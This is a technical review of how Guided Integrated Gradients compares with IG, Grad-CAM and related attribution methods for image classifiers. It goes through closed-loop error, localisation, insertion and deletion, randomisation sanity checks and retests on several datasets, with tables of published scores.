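Nobody knows the correct attribution for every pixel of a photograph, so researchers can only test maps indirectly. In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the attribution left over after a round trip, the agreement with human annotators, and how quickly restoring the highlighted pixels recovers the prediction. Guided IG beat IG in nearly every comparison. On ImageNet, however, both lost to Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer and produces coarse, blob-like maps.

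### Attribution around a closed path

Suppose a path starts at photograph A, passes through two random points B and C, and returns to A. The model's output is the same at both ends, so by completeness the attributions sum to zero, but completeness does not determine the attribution of each pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore define the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. Reversing a path flips the sign of every pixel's attribution, so each path cancels with its reverse, and the true attribution of every pixel is zero.

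They computed attributions for the three legs of each loop, added them up, and counted whatever remained on a pixel as error. With 50 loops on each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they had 10,000 loops in all. The mean squared errors, in units of $10^{-7}$, were:

| | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.82 | 5.94 | 6.71 |
| Guided IG | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.86 |
| Ratio | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

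Since these errors are squared, the typical error on a pixel was about half as large with Guided IG.

A low error here does not imply accurate attributions. A method that divided the change in output on each leg equally among all pixels would satisfy completeness, and because the three changes cancel, its error would be exactly zero even though its maps contained no information about the network. The error also depends on the overall size of the attributions. Guided IG moves pixels while their slopes are small, which should make its attributions smaller and reduce the error regardless of which pixels get the credit. Dividing the error by the average squared attribution on the legs would correct for this, but the published errors don't include this correction.

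IG's error is all variance if B and C come from the same distribution. A loop and its reverse are then equally likely, and IG gives them exactly opposite attributions, so its errors average out to zero over many loops. Guided IG has no such guarantee, because its path from B to A generally isn't the reverse of its path from A to B. For the function $xy+0.01x$ from the section on guarantees, the attributions for a trip from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and back sum to $(0,0)$ with IG but to about $(0.51, -0.51)$ with Guided IG. IG would win every comparison on two-leg loops, because its attributions for the two legs always cancel.

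The three-leg result is still decent evidence that Guided IG accumulates less random credit, as intended. Checking whether the remaining credit falls on the right pixels requires a different test.

### Agreement with human annotators

The localisation score measures how well a map picks out the object's pixels, which annotators have marked. It is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pixel inside the object has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. Only the order of the pixels matters, so doubling every attribution doesn't change the score.

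Kapishnikov and colleagues used photographs that had annotations and whose labelled class was among the network's top five predictions. That left 4,016 ImageNet photographs for MobileNet, 3,965 for Inception and 3,838 for ResNet. They also used 5,000 from Open Images, another large collection of annotated photographs. With a black baseline and 200 steps where a method needed them, the scores were:

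| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Single gradient | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.650 | 0.505 |
| IG | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 |
| Blur IG | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.619 |
| GIG(0) | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 |
| GIG(20) | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.474 |

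The improvement over IG is too large to be explained by sampling error. The two methods' scores on one photograph can differ by at most 1, so the standard error of the average difference over 3,965 photographs is at most 0.016. The observed difference for Inception, 0.057, is more than three times that, and the true standard error is probably much smaller. But this difference is an average, and the paper's supplement includes photographs on which IG localises the object better than Guided IG.

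The edge detector is a stricter baseline than chance. It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and never uses the network, yet it scores 0.61 because objects tend to have more edges than their backgrounds. On Inception, IG scores 0.045 higher than the edge detector and GIG(0) scores 0.102 higher. On Open Images, IG does worse than the edge detector and GIG(0) is only 0.024 better. A fixed bright blob in the middle of every map would be another useful control, since photographers tend to centre their subjects, but the 2021 comparison doesn't include one.

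### The Softmax Information Curve

The Softmax Information Curve (SIC) evaluates a map using the network's predictions instead of human annotations. It comes from *XRAI* (2019), whose first author also led the Guided IG paper. The test starts from a completely blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens the pixels with the highest attributions first. Each stage of the test measures the class probability and the amount of information in the partly sharpened image. *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* gives the compressed file size as one way to estimate that information. The score is the area under the curve of probability against information, so a map scores high if sharpening a few areas is enough to restore the prediction.

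For this test, Kapishnikov and colleagues used black and white baselines together:

| Photographs and network | Edge detector | IG | GIG(0) | GIG(20) | GIG(40) | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.300 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.371 | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.551 | 0.739 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.405 | 0.544 | 0.550 | 0.584 | 0.592 | 0.763 |
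| Open Images, ResNet | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.662 |

Without anchors, Guided IG barely improves on IG for ImageNet and is clearly worse on Open Images, at 0.634 against 0.694. With 40 anchors it beats IG everywhere. But localisation on ImageNet gets worse with anchors. For Inception with a black baseline, the score falls from 0.712 with no anchors to 0.690 with 40. The different baselines don't explain the opposite trends, because localisation on ImageNet also falls with black and white together. The suggested default of 20 anchors is therefore a compromise between the two tests.

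Grad-CAM's lead on ImageNet is far larger than any gain from Guided IG. This may be partly due to the shape of its maps, since sharpening one connected patch gives the network something it can recognise, while sharpening thousands of scattered pixels produces specks that compress badly and don't look like a photograph. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, Guided IG beats "other, related methods in nearly every experiment". That is fair for methods that attribute pixel by pixel along a path, but Grad-CAM beat stand-alone Guided IG in all six ImageNet comparisons, though it lost both comparisons on Open Images.

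SIC scores also need a random-mask control. On chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports 0.735 for Guided IG and 0.711 for IG, but also 0.683 for a random mask.

### Gains in combination with other methods

Guided IG can also supply the maps that SmoothGrad averages, or the attributions that XRAI adds up within segments of the image. These are the localisation scores with a black baseline:

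| Combination | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad + IG | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.662 |
| SmoothGrad + GIG(0) | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.649 |
| SmoothGrad + GIG(20) | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.685 |
| XRAI + IG | 0.731 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.631 |
| XRAI + GIG(0) | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.718 |
| XRAI + GIG(20) | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.719 |

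Under SmoothGrad, replacing IG with GIG(0) makes almost no difference, and in two of the four columns it lowers the score. Kapishnikov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad and Guided IG remove the same noise. With 20 anchors, the score rises by about 0.02 in every column.

Replacing IG with Guided IG gives a larger gain under XRAI, between 0.059 and 0.107 for GIG(0), and XRAI with Guided IG has the highest localisation score on all four sets of photographs, ahead of Grad-CAM. XRAI fills whole segments, which suits a test against object outlines, but XRAI with IG has the same advantage, so the difference between their scores is due to Guided IG. On the SIC, the same replacement (with 40 anchors) adds only about 0.02, for example raising the score from 0.736 to 0.752 on Inception.

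### Other tests based on changing pixels

Later comparisons mostly use a different set of faithfulness scores. Let $\phi$ be the class probability and $Q$ a list of fractions, such as 10%, 20% and so on. In the notation of Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, slightly simplified, the two basic scores are

$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\phi\big(x_{\text{bottom } q \text{ replaced}}\big), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\phi\big(x_{\text{top } q \text{ replaced}}\big)$$

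The replaced pixels take their values from a reference image, which may be black, grey or a blurred copy.

- *Insertion* (Ins) keeps the pixels with the highest attributions and replaces the rest. Higher is better, because the top pixels should be enough for the prediction.
- *Deletion* (Del) replaces the pixels with the highest attributions. Lower is better, because the prediction should collapse without them.
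- *DiffID* is insertion minus deletion, and higher is better.
- *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain) replaces the top pixels of the images in a dataset with mean values, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better.
- *ROAD* removes pixels without retraining, but fills the gaps with estimated values so that their shape is harder to recognise. Kim and colleagues report it as a gap between removing the least and the most relevant pixels first, with a larger gap being better.
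- *Sensitivity-n* removes random sets of pixels and measures how well the sum of their signed attributions predicts the change in the logit.

Insertion, deletion, DiffID, ROAR and ROAD use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. For $xy+0.01x$, IG returns $(0.51, 0.5)$ and Guided IG returns $(1.01, 0)$, so both rank $x$ first. With either map, inserting the pixels in that order raises the output from 0 to 0.01 and then to 1.01, and deleting $x$ lowers it straight to 0. None of these scores can show that Guided IG gives $y$ zero attribution even though the prediction depends on $y$.

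Whether pixels are ranked by signed or absolute attribution can affect the score more than the choice of method. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, computed insertion minus deletion for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50. When they ranked pixels by absolute value, SmoothGrad (applied to plain gradients) scored 0.165 and IG 0.080. When they kept only positive attributions, SmoothGrad dropped to 0.020 and IG stayed at 0.076. SmoothGrad is good at finding pixels that affect the prediction but poor at identifying which of them support it.

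The step size in deletion tests matters too. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with enormous images where the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the area. Ordinary deletion would remove all the evidence in the first step, so the paper uses logarithmically spaced steps. Any tiny feature could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Covering the object is not the same as explaining the model

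The localisation score counts attribution to bright foliage behind a goldfinch as an error, even if the network relied on that foliage. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) calls annotations a proxy because annotators can mark where the object is but not what the network used.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) presents a method with a setting that makes maps sharper or more diffuse. On a vision transformer, the localisation score fell from 0.723 to 0.461 as the maps spread from the object into its surroundings, some of which the network had used. The version tuned for localisation scored 0.711, against 0.644 for the next-best methods, AttnLRP and one other. But it was clearly less faithful than AttnLRP on a test that removes the top-ranked pixels.

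Other localisation scores also have loopholes. In the *pointing game*, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies on the object. KernelSHAP led that test in the same paper with 0.961, because its maps are constant over large patches and a hit required only one pixel of the brightest patch to touch the object. When the researchers drew one pixel at random from that patch, KernelSHAP lost its lead. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* notes that a uniform map would score a perfect 1 if every tie counted as a hit. An *energy-based* version measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object, but the result depends on how each method scales its map and where it puts zero. Outside localisation, an all-zero map also gets the best possible score on a common measure of simplicity, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026).

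Localisation is usually defended as a measure that still works on average, because a network that names thousands of objects correctly must often be using the objects. Kapishnikov and colleagues also kept only photographs where the network ranked the right class in its top five. This is a reasonable defence of comparing methods over 4,000 photographs, but it doesn't help someone judge a single map, because the network may have relied on the background in that photograph. It also doesn't rule out that part of Guided IG's gain comes from suppressing background pixels that the network did use. The SIC results reduce this worry, at least for versions with anchors, since those gains don't depend on annotators.

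### Removed pixels make unnatural images

Partly deleted photographs are unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the class score may come from the damage to the image rather than the loss of evidence for the class. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class, since cutting out a banana leaves a banana-shaped hole.

Zhang and McMillan show how misleading a high insertion score can be by searching directly for the pixel order that maximises it. The resulting maps had the highest insertion scores on every network they tried, but were fragmented and noisy, and the search could even make a network predict the chosen class from an all-black image. They then looked for the internal channels that supported the original prediction, switching them off one at a time until the class probability had halved. With those channels off, the maps kept around 80% of their insertion score,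 so the highlighted pixels had mostly been triggering the class through channels other than those that supported the original prediction.

Guided IG doesn't search for a high insertion score, so it is less likely to benefit from this weakness. But the result still makes a small advantage in insertion weak evidence by itself that its maps are better.

Researchers have responded by changing the tests. A blurred reference avoids hard black edges. DiffID subtracts one curve from the other, which cancels damage that affects both equally but not damage that affects only one. ROAD fills the removed region with estimated pixels so that the region's shape reveals less, but the estimates are still not real pixels.

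ROAR goes furthest in dealing with the unfamiliarity of altered images, because it trains a new network on them. But this means it evaluates a different network from the original. If the original network recognised finches by their beaks, the new one might simply learn to use wings once the beaks were removed. Its accuracy would stay high, and a map that had correctly highlighted the beaks would get a bad score. ROAR also needs a new round of training for every method and every fraction of pixels removed. Kim and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images.

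*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) concludes that rankings of attribution methods are untrustworthy because these measures depend so much on arbitrary choices. That seems too pessimistic when several tests with different weaknesses agree, as they do that GIG(20) beats IG on ImageNet. But the dependence on arbitrary choices is a good reason to ignore differences of one or two hundredths.

### Maps that survive random weights

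A map that explains what a network has learned should look different for a network that hasn't learned it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. The first test replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map at each stage. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

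IG's results were mixed. In the IG map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after random weights had replaced the learned ones in several blocks of Inception v3. Pixels kept much of their order when ranked by absolute attribution, which determines how bright they look in the map. But the rank correlation between signed maps, which also show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

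*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) traces this to IG's multiplication by $x-x'$, which favours bright pixels when the baseline is black, whatever the network has learned. Guided IG has the same factor, because a pixel's attribution is the distance it moves times the average slope of the network's output with respect to that pixel while it moves.

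There seems to be no published randomisation test of Guided IG. The *Iterated Integrated Attributions* supplement, for instance, lists Guided IG among the methods it compares but runs this test only on its own method. Randomising the weights should affect Guided IG in one way that it doesn't affect IG, because it also changes the order in which pixels move. But the outline of a bright object on a dark background would probably still show in the map.

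Failing such a test is less damning than it sounds. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise helps a method pass. The tests often compare maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the "method" passes with nearly the best possible score. This matters for any comparison between IG and Guided IG. If Guided IG really is less noisy, it could do worse than IG on this test for that reason alone.

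Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is also correct. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of plain lake, the layers above them can't either. In ResNet-34, the class logits before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated, because skip connections carry much of the signal past that layer. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly under randomisation, clearly outperformed both IG and the plain gradient when they blurred regions in order of attribution and tracked the prediction. They still accept that a good map should depend on the weights, but argue against ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation.

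Recent results vary with the task and the measure of similarity. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, IG did fairly well when all the weights were random. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to its randomised version, but the two maps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, about what chance would give. The high cosine similarity doesn't clearly show a failure, because smooth maps of positive numbers have one almost regardless of their content.

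In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of diseased crops, randomising the classifier layer left SmoothGrad maps with a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. That study smoothed plain gradients on 40 images, so it doesn't establish how SmoothGrad behaves with Guided IG, but it is a reason to run the randomisation test on the combination before trusting its high localisation scores. Sarpong and Commey regard randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. This evidence fits their view if "passing" means that a map changes noticeably, rather than that it changes more than a rival method's map.

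### Judging one map

Scores averaged over thousands of photographs can't tell a user whether a particular bright patch is noise. The following procedure tests the patch directly, on the network in question:

1. Check completeness and the number of steps first, so that numerical error is out of the way.
2. Replace the bright patch with a blurred copy and record the class score. Then restore it and try again with values estimated from the surrounding pixels.
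3. Do the same to several patches of equal size and shape elsewhere, including some that are dark in the map. The bright patch matters if removing it lowers the score clearly more than removing the others does, with both kinds of filling.
4. If removing it makes no difference, remove it together with the other bright patches. The network may have the same evidence twice, in which case losing one copy does no harm. If the patch still makes no difference, treat it as noise.
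5. Remove any dark part of the object that ought to matter, such as the bird's beak. A large drop means that Guided IG has given too little credit to something the prediction needs.
6. Randomise all the weights with a few different seeds and recompute the map with the same settings. Compare the signed rank correlation and the overlap of the brightest 10% of pixels, where chance gives 10%. Comparing each map with a plain picture of $|x-x'|$ as well shows how much of it is simply the photograph.
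7. Look at the object's outline last. A patch in the background that passed the third or fourth step is evidence about the model, and a developer should investigate it instead of smoothing it away.

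## Checking whether the gains hold on other datasets

Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran their localisation test on 165 retinal photographs, where Guided IG without anchors did far worse than IG. The network was an Inception-v4 trained to recognise diabetic retinopathy. These are the scores with a black baseline, next to those for the Inception network on ImageNet:

| Method | Retina | ImageNet |
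|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.643 | 0.610 |
| Single gradient | 0.801 | 0.634 |
| IG | 0.833 | 0.655 |
| GIG(0) | 0.619 | 0.712 |
| GIG(20) | 0.863 | 0.696 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.837 | 0.761 |
| SmoothGrad + IG | 0.637 | 0.773 |
| XRAI + IG | 0.793 | 0.765 |

GIG(0), which is Guided IG without anchors, beats IG on ImageNet but has the lowest retinal score, below even the edge detector. Guided IG with 20 anchors has the highest retinal score.

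GIG(0) trails IG by 0.214 on average. That gap is too large to be chance, because with 165 photographs the standard error of the average difference between two methods is at most 0.078. GIG(20)'s lead of 0.030 over IG is less certain. It would be nearly four standard errors if the difference had a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs, but less than two if the standard deviation were 0.2. The paper gives only averages, so we can't tell which is closer.

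### Why small lesions might reverse the result

Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that Guided IG seems to rely on anchors for retinal images, but they don't explain why. The explanations below are conjecture.

One possibility is that the path creates false lesions. Diabetic retinopathy shows up as tiny red dots, dark haemorrhages and bright yellowish deposits. Partway along a GIG(0) path from a black baseline, some colour values have reached their final level while their neighbours are still at zero, so the intermediate image is a retina with dark specks. A network trained to find dark specks could respond to them, and healthy pixels would then receive attribution for removing them. Such specks are less likely to resemble a bird or a flower pot, which may be why ImageNet scores don't fall. Anchors would help because they keep all the pixels at a similar stage of completion.

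Two other results fit this explanation. First, GIG(0)'s score falls to 0.544 when averaged over black and white baselines and to 0.510 with two random baselines. A white baseline would leave bright specks, and a random one would leave both bright and dark ones. Second, SmoothGrad, which adds speckle to the photograph itself, cuts IG's score from 0.833 to 0.637. Kapishnikov and colleagues instead suggest that SmoothGrad lowers the score because sparse attributions score better on this dataset and smoothing destroys that sparsity.

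GIG(0) might also be too sparse. If it gives high attribution to a few pixels in each lesion and almost none to the rest, most lesion pixels rank no higher than healthy tissue. Loosely drawn annotations would make this worse. *Weakly supervised lesion localization for age-related macular degeneration detection*, on another retinal disease, reports that ophthalmologists tend to include background pixels in their boxes. Suppose a lesion fills a quarter of its box. A map that highlights exactly the lesion and leaves everything else at zero would score only 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, because pixels in the rest of the box tie with the background.

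With a black baseline, the black surround of a retinal photograph gets zero attribution, so almost any lesion pixel outranks it, which raises the scores. If the retina fills a circle that just touches the edges of a square image, the surround makes up 21% of the area. A method that ranked pixels at random within the retina would then score about 0.61, close to GIG(0)'s 0.619. IG's 0.833 would correspond to about 0.79 within the retina. The actual photographs may be cropped differently, but the calculation suggests that GIG(0) found lesions within the retina barely better than chance. The surround could also explain part of IG's drop with random baselines, which allow it to receive attribution.

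A test on healthy retinas could distinguish between the two explanations for GIG(0). If the path creates false lesions, the disease score should rise partway along it and fall by the end, leaving attribution scattered over healthy tissue. The score should not rise and fall this way if the maps are merely too sparse.

### Baselines and anchors by dataset

Kapishnikov and colleagues repeated the localisation test with three baselines and four numbers of anchors. "B+W" stands for the average of the maps from a black and a white baseline, and "random" for the average over two random images:

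| Photographs and baseline | IG | GIG(0) | GIG(10) | GIG(20) | GIG(40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, black | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.690 |
| ImageNet, B+W | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.706 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.704 | 0.698 |
| Open Images, black | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| Open Images, B+W | 0.572 | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.634 |
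| Open Images, random | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.613 |
| Retina, black | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Retina, B+W | 0.824 | 0.544 | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Retina, random | 0.791 | 0.510 | 0.751 | 0.792 | 0.794 |

On ImageNet, more anchors lower the score with every baseline. On Open Images, the number of anchors makes little difference. On the retina dataset, the first ten anchors make a large difference and the next thirty add little, except with random baselines. GIG(20) beats IG in all nine rows, which supports the paper's advice to use 20 anchors with a black or a black-and-white baseline.

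The size of Guided IG's lead depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, GIG(20) is ahead of IG by 0.041 on ImageNet, 0.067 on Open Images and 0.030 on the retinal images. With random baselines, the leads shrink to 0.015, 0.017 and 0.001. On natural images, changing IG's baseline therefore achieves much of the gain that Guided IG shows over IG with a black baseline. If each method uses its best setting for each dataset, Guided IG leads by 0.049, 0.039 and 0.032. Even this comparison slightly favors Guided IG, because it has twelve settings to choose from and IG has three.

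The gains under XRAI depend even more on the baseline. With the black baseline reported in the previous section, XRAI with GIG(0) scored well above XRAI with IG. With two random baselines, they tie at 0.843 on ImageNet, and XRAI with IG scores higher on Open Images, at 0.747 to 0.674. Adding 20 anchors raises the Guided IG score on Open Images to 0.744, which is still no better than IG.

A newer test with a faithfulness score instead of human annotations found a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues computed DiffID (insertion minus deletion, higher is better) for 500 ImageNet photographs on ResNet18:

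| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

With a black baseline, Guided IG scores 0.098 higher than IG. Keeping IG but replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image raises the score by 0.147. With the blurred baseline, Guided IG scores slightly lower than IG. Guided IG's scores vary less across baselines, with a range of 0.078 compared with 0.147 for IG, and its best score is 0.028 higher than IG's best. Users who can't tell which baseline suits their data therefore have some reason to prefer Guided IG.

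### Pet breeds and flowers

Kim and colleagues also tested Guided IG on two datasets that are absent from the 2021 paper. One contains 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and the other 102 species of flowers. The networks had first learned ImageNet and then received further training on these photographs. Each cell gives DiffID for IG, then for Guided IG, both with a black baseline:

| Photographs | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
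|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.159 → 0.251 | 0.240 → 0.281 | 0.192 → 0.303 |
| Pet breeds | 0.379 → 0.363 | 0.526 → 0.471 | 0.344 → 0.359 |
| Flowers | 0.177 → 0.189 | 0.318 → 0.259 | 0.255 → 0.261 |

Guided IG wins on all three networks for ImageNet, by 0.041 to 0.111. On pets and flowers, it wins three of the six cases by 0.015 or less and loses the other three. Two of those losses, both on VGG16, are by more than 0.05.

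Kim and colleagues don't discuss why the advantage disappears. There are two possible explanations, both untested. Pets and flowers often fill the frame, which would leave less background speckle to remove, and telling similar breeds apart may depend on fine details that help only in combination.

The gains seem to depend on the network as well as the photographs. Guided IG has its smallest gain on ImageNet and its largest losses on other datasets with VGG16, a network the 2021 paper did not include. On ROAD, Guided IG beats IG for ImageNet photographs on ResNet18 (0.176 against 0.151) and InceptionV3 (0.256 against 0.213), but does worse on VGG16 (0.196 against 0.207).

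Guided IG has a worse overall ROAD score than IG on VGG16 because of its lowest-ranked pixels. When the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, Guided IG's ranking destroys the prediction faster than IG's, scoring 0.025 against 0.049 (lower is better). When the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, it preserves the prediction less well, scoring 0.220 against 0.256 (higher is better). Its lowest-ranked pixels therefore seem to include more pixels that the network needs. We would expect this if Guided IG sometimes gives needed pixels no credit, as it did for the function $xy+0.01x$.

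Kim and colleagues also measured localisation on ImageNet in three ways, and their results only partly confirm those of 2021. In the pointing game, Guided IG scored higher than IG on ResNet18 and InceptionV3 but lower on VGG16 (0.583 against 0.633). The pattern was the same when they compared the highest-scoring pixels in each map with object outlines from SAM 2, a segmentation model. But when they measured overlap with ImageNet's rectangular boxes, Guided IG did worse on all three networks, for example 0.422 against 0.485 on InceptionV3. A map that concentrates attribution on a few pixels would cover little of a box, which may explain the lower overlap.

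### Questions, silicon wafers and faces

Zhuo and Ge compared the methods on four kinds of data. They used the localisation score and also added up the normalised attributions inside the marked region. Two further scores work like insertion and deletion, with words instead of pixels for the questions. Each cell gives the result for IG, then for Guided IG:

| Data | Localisation (higher is better) | Sum inside the region (higher) | Adding (higher) | Deleting (lower) |
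|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.536 → 0.599 | 0.327 → 0.464 | 0.476 → 0.545 | 0.205 → 0.212 |
| TREC questions | – | – | 0.937 → 0.938 | 0.159 → 0.156 |
| Wafer maps | 0.732 → 0.758 | 0.342 → 0.450 | 0.829 → 0.789 | 0.061 → 0.050 |
| CelebA faces | 0.705 → 0.653 | 0.175 → 0.225 | 0.740 → 0.744 | 0.314 → 0.370 |

The ImageNet results largely agree with those from 2021. On the TREC questions, which have at most 37 words, the two methods perform almost equally. The results on wafer maps are mixed. Guided IG finds the defects better, and deleting its top pixels hurts the prediction more, but adding those pixels restores the prediction less well.

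On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, a MobileNet-v2 model predicted 40 attributes such as black hair or a smile. Guided IG's localisation score is clearly lower than IG's, and both are below the plain gradient's 0.748. Zhuo and Ge criticise the black baseline because it makes both methods ignore black pixels, such as those in black hair. The baseline alone can't explain why Guided IG scores lower than IG, since both methods used it.

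In the face results, Guided IG puts a larger sum of attributions inside the marked region but ranks the region's pixels lower on average. It may be giving a few pixels a lot of credit and the rest almost none, which would help explain both results. The marked regions also exaggerate the problem, because they come from a model that divides a face into parts, not from annotators. For "wearing necktie", the region is all of the clothing, so a map that highlighted only the tie would score poorly even if the network used nothing else.

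Zhuo and Ge varied the baseline for the wafer maps, and the choice of baseline again mattered more than the choice of path. Replacing IG's black baseline with training images raised its localisation score from 0.732 to 0.810, a larger gain than switching to Guided IG. Guided IG scored 0.804 with the same training images. Zhuo and Ge's own method creates an artificial baseline by altering the wafer map until the network's internal response resembles its response to a normal wafer. With that baseline, IG scored 0.845 and Guided IG scored 0.781.

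Their last comparison used XAI-BENCH, a benchmark of synthetic data. The network had five input numbers, two of which had no effect on the correct answer. Guided IG was worse than IG on three of the five scores:

| Score | Random attributions | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | −0.033 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Monotonicity (higher) | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.463 |
| Remove and retrain (higher) | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.359 |
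| Agreement with Shapley values (higher) | −0.060 | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| Infidelity (lower) | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The differences are small, and the monotonicity score is not very informative because random attributions score nearly as well as Guided IG and better than IG. The gap in agreement with Shapley values is easier to interpret. A *Shapley value* is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. With only five inputs, Guided IG may well move them almost one at a time, which would make its result depend heavily on a single order.

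### How much weight the retests deserve

Both sets of retests come from researchers promoting competing methods, Spectral IG in one case and IG² in the other. They had a reason to tune their own method carefully and run the others with standard settings. They had less at stake in whether IG or Guided IG performed better, so their comparison of those two may be more impartial than the one in the 2021 paper, which promoted Guided IG.

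A more serious weakness is that neither paper mentions anchors. Kim and colleagues list 200 steps, a fraction of 10% and a black baseline for Guided IG, but not the number of anchors or the corridor width. If they ran GIG(0), the version without anchors, the losses on pets and flowers might disappear with 20 anchors, as the loss on retinas did. If their code used a narrow corridor by default, widening it might change the results in either direction. The retests show that Guided IG can lose its advantage on new data, but not that every version of it would.

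### Medical scans, transformers and satellite images

There is little independent evidence on medical images. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* evaluated both Guided IG and IG without proposing a competing method. On chest X-rays, Guided IG had a small lead over IG on the Softmax Information Curve. On MRI scans of brain tumours, Guided IG scored 0.536 and IG scored lower, but a random mask scored 0.705, higher than every method tested.

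The random mask's success probably reflects the test more than the maps. The study estimated the information in a partly sharpened image from its histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness, whereas Kapishnikov and colleagues used the size of the compressed file. Scattered sharp pixels make a file harder to compress, but a histogram doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so a random mask isn't penalized for scattering them. The study advises caution with this score. When it measured accuracy instead of class probability, Guided IG and IG both scored close to zero on both kinds of scan.

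Another weakness of the X-ray result is that the network being explained classified only 7 of 19 COVID-19 test cases correctly. Radiologists had outlined the tumours in the MRI scans, so the study could have computed a localisation score for those, but it compared the maps with the outlines by eye.

Zeineldin, Karar and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors*, likewise compared maps by eye for a network that grades tumours. They found that IG and Guided IG both brought out fine detail but didn't distinguish between the classes, and they preferred SmoothGrad. *Explainable AI-driven diagnosis model for early glaucoma detection* describes Guided IG for retinal photographs using the formula without anchors. Implementing that formula as written produces the version that failed on the retinas in 2021.

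None of these comparisons includes a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* reports that gradients in such networks are often noisy, but deals with the noise by combining IG with SmoothGrad. It averages squared attributions over five noisy copies of each scan, so the result no longer shows which regions count against the prediction. Results from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers, because the intermediate images in Guided IG mix complete and missing pixels within a single patch, and none of these studies measured how a transformer responds to that.

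These comparisons also leave out satellite images, which often have more than three channels, including infrared or radar, with very different ranges of values. Guided IG, unlike IG, is sensitive to a change of units, so its map of a satellite image could depend on how the channels are normalised.

### A pilot for new data

Since the best settings differ between datasets, anyone using Guided IG on a new kind of image should first compare it with IG on a small sample.

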